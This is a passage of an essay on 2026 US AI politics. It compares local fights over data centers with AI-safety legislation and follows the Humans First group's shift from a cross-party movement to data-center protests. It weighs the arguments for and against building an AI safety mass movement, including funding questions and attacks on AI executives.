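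Cullimore, who was expected to succeed Adams as Senate president, lost to a Democrat in November, and Republicans chose Evan Vickers instead. Hollist will chair the Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee, making her the only newcomer in either chamber to lead a standing committee, according to KSL's *Incoming lawmaker who unseated Utah Senate president tapped as committee chair*. The committee's interim version was one of those that studied data centers over the summer, so she may have real influence on any new rules.

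### Stopping a building and testing a model

Neither Utah candidate was simply for or against AI. Fiefia, who wanted to regulate AI developers, said he would support data centers "if it is a true net benefit for people." McCay, who was happy to see the safety bill die, opposed giving developers taxpayer incentives to build "in a desert." So a voter who disliked data centers could reasonably have preferred McCay, even though Fiefia was the better choice for anyone worried about dangerous models.

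| | Data-center limits | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Whoever builds on the site | The company that trains the model |
| What the rules cover | Land, water, power, noise | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| Who can impose them | Counties, cities, states, Congress | States, unless Congress preempts them, and Congress |
| Latest result in Utah | Box Elder County's ban, December 2026 | HB 286 died in the House, 2026 |

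None of Adams's six conditions concerned what the computers at Stratos would be used for. Even if O'Leary met all of them, a company renting the site could still train a model there without testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If the county had blocked Stratos, the company could have trained the same model in another state.

Enough data center moratoria would slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, and some people who fear advanced AI would welcome that. But the scarcity wouldn't require developers to look for dangers or report accidents, and they might cut safety work first to save computing power for products.

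AI safety and opposition to data centers can share candidates, such as Micah Lasher in Manhattan, but the two causes can also conflict. In Wisconsin, Hong's bill for a data center moratorium had nine cosponsors in the state Assembly, while a bill to regulate data centers had 49. One of her rivals complained that the candidates benefiting from anger over data centers were the least able to pass anything. An AI safety group that joined such a campaign might win its primaries but find that the new legislators had promised their voters something other than AI safety.

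Michael McKell, the Senate sponsor of Fiefia's safety bill, is the new majority whip, and Snider, who moved to set the bill aside, remains House majority leader. When the legislature meets on January 20, a member alarmed by Adams's defeat will be able to vote for closed-loop cooling and a weaker MIDA and tell voters they were heard, without reviving the safety bill.

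## Humans First and the case for and against a mass movement

Humans First set out in early 2026 to build a popular movement against the power of AI companies, and by July it was organizing protests against data centers. Its chair, Amy Kremer, once ran Tea Party Express. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), she compared the current gap between elites and the conservative base to the one that produced the Tea Party. Her group is the most direct attempt so far to repeat the Tea Party's rise around AI.

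### A loan and a launch

Joe Allen, a regular on Steve Bannon's show, wanted a lasting conservative opposition to AI. He objects above all to transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. He didn't think AI would destroy humanity, but he thought warnings that it would could start a movement. In the summer of 2025 he began discussing one with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches the dangers of AI and lobbies on them. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the new group in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

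The Center also lent the group money. By August the group hadn't repaid the loan, and Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer how much it was. Transformer is a main source for this history, and it discloses its own connection to the Center. Its primary funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, gave the Center more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024.

Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group with two wings. Kremer led the conservative wing, on the recommendation of Brendan Steinhauser, the former FreedomWorks organizer. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing. Spitfire News reported that the group held nine town halls in its first weeks, four of them in Florida.

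Humans First held its New York meeting in a church hall in the district where Alex Bores was running. Close to 75 people came, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Jeremy Ornstein, a former Sunrise Movement organizer, opened the meeting.

The group's main campaign at the time was a pledge for politicians to refuse money from "Big AI." According to Spitfire News, the pledge covered 11 companies, including OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, plus anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. It therefore included companies with ties to both sides of the fight over Bores. Neither outlet named a politician who had signed.

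### The split between left and right

On the night of the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that portrayed Humans First as a front for progressive donors. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play." His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk shared it.

A month later Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the cross-party version was "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right talked and worked too differently. Transformer argues that the attacks also played a significant part, because Trump listened to some of the critics and distrusts groups friendly with Democrats.

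Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan group, left. He told Transformer that the idea might be a pipe dream, but that he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe." The left wing was supposed to become a separate organization, but McCoy left before that happened.

Kremer's new staff and advisers included Chris Barron, who had spoken for Trump's 2016 campaign, and Sarah Makin, an adviser in his first administration. Kremer had organized the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

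These credentials could in principle ease a Republican legislator's biggest worry, that Trump will treat a vote for AI rules as disloyal. They haven't done so yet. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

### Protests against data centers

In May the group organized the letter in which Bannon and other Trump allies asked that the most powerful models require government approval before release. The signers compared those models to nuclear systems and aviation and warned that the models could help people design bioweapons, Axios reported. The letter was the closest Humans First came to campaigning for AI oversight. A month later the group announced a national day of protest against data centers.

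Data center opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18 (Reuters, *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026). Many were tiny, with about a dozen people in Atlanta and another dozen in Tyler, Texas. An organizer in California's Imperial County counted around 50 in heat above 100 degrees. If each protest had drawn 50 people, the total would have been about 7,100, while the Tea Party's tax-day rallies in 2009 drew hundreds of thousands.

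In most of the states with the most protests, the protests also came too late to make legislators worry about a 2026 primary. Of the six states for which Reuters gave separate totals (Texas, Georgia, California, Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana), only Florida had yet to hold its main primaries. House members in the other five won't face primary voters again until 2028.

Kremer followed the protests with a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. She announced it on Fox News in August (Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*), and it reached Lincoln, Illinois, in late September (Raju (2026), in *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, pointed out that the tour made trouble for Republicans in close general elections and that Kremer was a Georgia member of the party's national committee.

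Humans First doesn't seem to have named any incumbent it would try to defeat in a primary. The closest Kremer came to pressuring a single legislator was in March, when she led a group to the office of Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill. The bill would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots unless a parent agreed. The state Senate had passed it, but Perez said the House wouldn't vote on it.

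The group's legal form may be one reason for the lack of targets. In March it said on its website that it had applied to become a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and US tax law bars those from supporting or opposing candidates. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that the founders also set up a companion lobbying entity, which might have more freedom to do so. But a legislator looking at Humans First in 2026 would have seen no money for a challenger, no list of targets and, in most places, a very small crowd.

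### The case for organized voters

Supporters of a mass movement point to polls. Kremer cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted guardrails on AI, though few of them choose candidates based on the issue. McCoy argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and that whoever has organized by then will shape it. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he said AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together."

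The National Rifle Association, which represents gun owners, is the usual model for this. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school in 2012, about 90 percent of Americans in polls supported wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate bill got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The association opposed the bill and had members who would vote against a legislator over guns alone. A minority like that can defeat a large majority whose members vote on other issues.

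Small blocs can matter even more in a primary. Each voter who changes sides moves the margin by two votes, so about 600 people switching could have erased Valerie Foushee's lead on primary night in North Carolina.

The comparison with gun owners has limits. The association also spent more than $50 million on the 2016 elections, so its example doesn't show that votes can replace money. It had built its membership over generations by offering training, magazines and a shared hobby, and gun owners have something to lose. Few people have that kind of personal stake in whether a company audits its models, but people who live beside a planned data center also have something to lose, which helps explain why Humans First went where it did.

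Expert lobbying on AI safety has won gains that didn't last. AI safety researchers helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked it after returning to office. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the order among several fragile successes of expert lobbying. It also quotes Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, as arguing that movements suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably because they can press for caution across many issues.

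The experts' main fear about AI isn't the public's, which makes a mass movement harder to build. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, last among their concerns about AI. Supporters of a movement accept this and want to begin with jobs, children and data centers. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination. McCoy calls them symptoms of one disease, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives have too much power.

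The protests of 2026 support part of this argument. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI. People protested over data centers in 42 states, many of them in places where no one had ever held a protest about superintelligence. At one of these protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people stayed through wildfire smoke and flash floods.

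The Kenilworth crowd was a mixture of Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. That mixture broadens the movement but weakens its primary threat. In primaries open only to a party's own voters, a thousand activists split evenly between the parties have at most 500 votes in either one, and fewer if some belong to neither party. Kremer's decision to organize only conservatives gave up breadth, but it is the better plan for making Republican incumbents worry about their nominations.

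### Leicht's case against building one

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the best-known case against a mass movement, in September 2025, six months before Humans First launched.

The technical arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn crowds, so organizers will have to recruit people who are worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those people will commit to a few simple demands. But experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help as the technology changes. A movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have a useless demand today. Popular movements struggle to change their demands because members see it as betrayal.

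Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift toward whatever its members already cared about, and other populist causes to capture it, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without drifting from their goal because they can count road deaths.

He also thinks a movement would damage existing AI safety advocacy. Politicians take a few thousand callers seriously because they assume that many more voters feel the same way. If a foundation paid to assemble those callers, politicians can ignore them, and may then ignore people who would have called anyway. Any embarrassment in the movement would also hurt the reputation of the careful policy organizations that share its donors.

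Leicht would rather see many narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. His example is Encode, which combined its appeal to young people with support for laws against sexual images of children. The Senate's removal of the ban on state AI laws in 2025 supports his view, since musicians, parents and governors each had their own reason to oppose the ban. But the FRONTIER Act shows the weakness of relying on such groups, because it would override state oversight of developers while leaving child-safety laws alone. Narrow groups can be won over one at a time with separate concessions, and none of those three has audits of AI models as its own cause.

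### Did the demands drift?

Humans First asked for four different things in its first five months:

| 2026 | Demand | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| March | Refuse money from AI companies and their big investors | Politicians generally |
| March | Pass the Florida AI bill | The speaker of the Florida House |
| May | Test and approve the most powerful models before release | President Trump |
| July | End the "unaccountable" building of data centers | Officials at every level |

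Leicht predicted something like this, although he expected members' other worries to take over. In this case, the leaders sought out people who were already angry. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the Kenilworth protest, was already campaigning against a local data center with her neighbors. She learned who Kremer was only that day, and she had already heard from progressives who didn't want to march with a conservative group. Few of the protesters Transformer interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

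Kremer could not hold protesters or other organizers to her position. She told Reuters that she opposes data-center moratoriums, but the Kenilworth protesters wanted construction stopped immediately. Other organizers wanted transparency, protection for water supplies and well-paid union jobs.

Leicht cited the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a coalition that couldn't move on to another subject. A reader objected that changing demands can be a strength, since much the same coalition had reunited behind the same leader over migration and the claim that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader added that this kind of expansion seldom produces good policy, which supports Leicht's argument more than it weakens it. Humans First may well survive its changes of subject, but AI oversight may gain nothing from that.

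The more useful test is what politicians offered in return. *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) reports that by the summer Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, was promising in advertisements to protect communities from data centers. *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* (Weigel, 2026) describes a growing number of Republican candidates calling for "guardrails" and an end to the industry's tax breaks. Others pledged to pause construction. None of these promises requires a developer to test a model, and most would probably have come without Humans First, since local opponents had been organizing longer.

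Supporters can answer that people who join over electricity bills will stay for the movement's other concerns. Kremer raises AI safety when she meets members of Congress, as she did on July 22, but so far there is little sign that the protesters have taken up the issue.

The shift to data centers also made her problem with Trump worse. He promotes them loudly, and in late summer he mocked the places that resist them as "backwards and poor," according to NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution*. Republican legislators can defy him most easily on bills he hasn't noticed. He might not have noticed a state bill on incident reports, but he was certainly paying attention to data centers.

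### Who paid for it

In The Dossier, Schachtel charges that Humans First is astroturf, a campaign that poses as a grassroots movement while someone else pays for it and runs it. Several facts behind the charge are accurate. Staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, and the group's early publicity didn't feature them. The Center had received millions of dollars from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. That foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which charitable causes do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.

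His conclusion that the purpose was censorship is much weaker. The May letter was about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, not about what chatbots may say. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, so a front for him would probably not have asked politicians to refuse Anthropic's money. Another critic claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in the group's photographs were AI-generated.

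Kremer says that Moskovitz hasn't given the Center money for several years, that the group was independent by the time she joined, and that it has taken nothing from him. Ornstein acknowledged the Center's role when NBC News asked in March. But in August the loan was still outstanding, its size hadn't been disclosed, and the group didn't answer when Transformer asked about other funders. A group that asks politicians to refuse certain donors invites questions about its own, and publishing the size of the loan would have done it little harm.

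Leicht correctly predicted that the charge would come quickly. Sacks's post reached far more people than any town hall. There is less evidence of the wider damage Leicht expected, that politicians would stop believing the public's concern is real. Republican candidates kept changing their positions on data centers all summer, and voters sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure in November. Suspicion seems to have fallen on Humans First and not on the people who turned up. Politicians may find it easier to dismiss support for testing AI models as bought, because the public is quieter on that issue and the Center's interest is plainer.

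Leicht's best example also needs qualifying. He argues that the calls against the ban on state AI laws worked in 2025 because senators thought the anger was genuine. But Bannon and Mike Davis organized those calls on the air, with a telephone campaign behind them. Senators evidently didn't mind that the calls were organized. It probably mattered more that the organizers were well-known conservatives talking to their own audience, and that AI safety donors had no visible part in the campaign.

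Sherman, the YouTube host, accused Leicht of wanting to leave everyone's survival to "some small group in SF." Leicht replied that he had no objection to people taking up the issue, only to anyone building the movement strategically, and that if the public already wanted a movement, it wouldn't need building. That last claim goes too far, because the Tea Party's supporters were sincere and they still had FreedomWorks, bus tours and paid staff. People don't act on their opinions without organizers, and organizers need salaries. Small donations from members would be the best answer to the astroturf charge. Kremer said in May that she was raising money, but how much she has raised isn't public.

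### Threats and attacks

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters and reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days they also arrested two people over shots at the same house, apparently in an unrelated incident, and released them while the police investigation continued.

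The man arrested on April 10 had written online about the risk of human extinction from AI. Over about two years, he had posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. PauseAI condemned the attack and forbids members from breaking the law.

Critics see this as evidence that telling the public that AI companies may kill everyone is dangerous. An earlier, less serious incident involved the Center for AI Safety, which hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

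Transformer's essay in favor of a broader movement draws the opposite lesson. Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack on Altman, which suggests that the anger exists whether or not anyone organizes it. On this view, meetings and elections give angry people something better to do, and decades of climate campaigning haven't led to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

The one known case doesn't fit this argument neatly. The suspect had already found a lawful organization, and it didn't stop him. But 34 messages in two years is hardly membership, and PauseAI's small protests may not offer much to someone who believes the world is about to end.

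Research on protest doesn't settle the matter either. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a "radical flank," the more extreme part of a movement, can raise a subject's profile and help the moderates, or can damage the whole movement's reputation. She credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation even though the public disliked its methods. She thinks violence is the kind of tactic most likely to bring down the whole movement. Leicht adds that moderates gain only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, which is difficult when both depend on the same few funders.

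The firebombing of Altman's home had no obvious effect on policy, and five weeks later the White House was considering several ways to tighten its approach to the most powerful models. That same month, Nathan Leamer, who helps run Leading the Future's advocacy arm, criticized Kremer without invoking the firebombing. He instead compared her to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille, an allusion to the storming of the Capitol.
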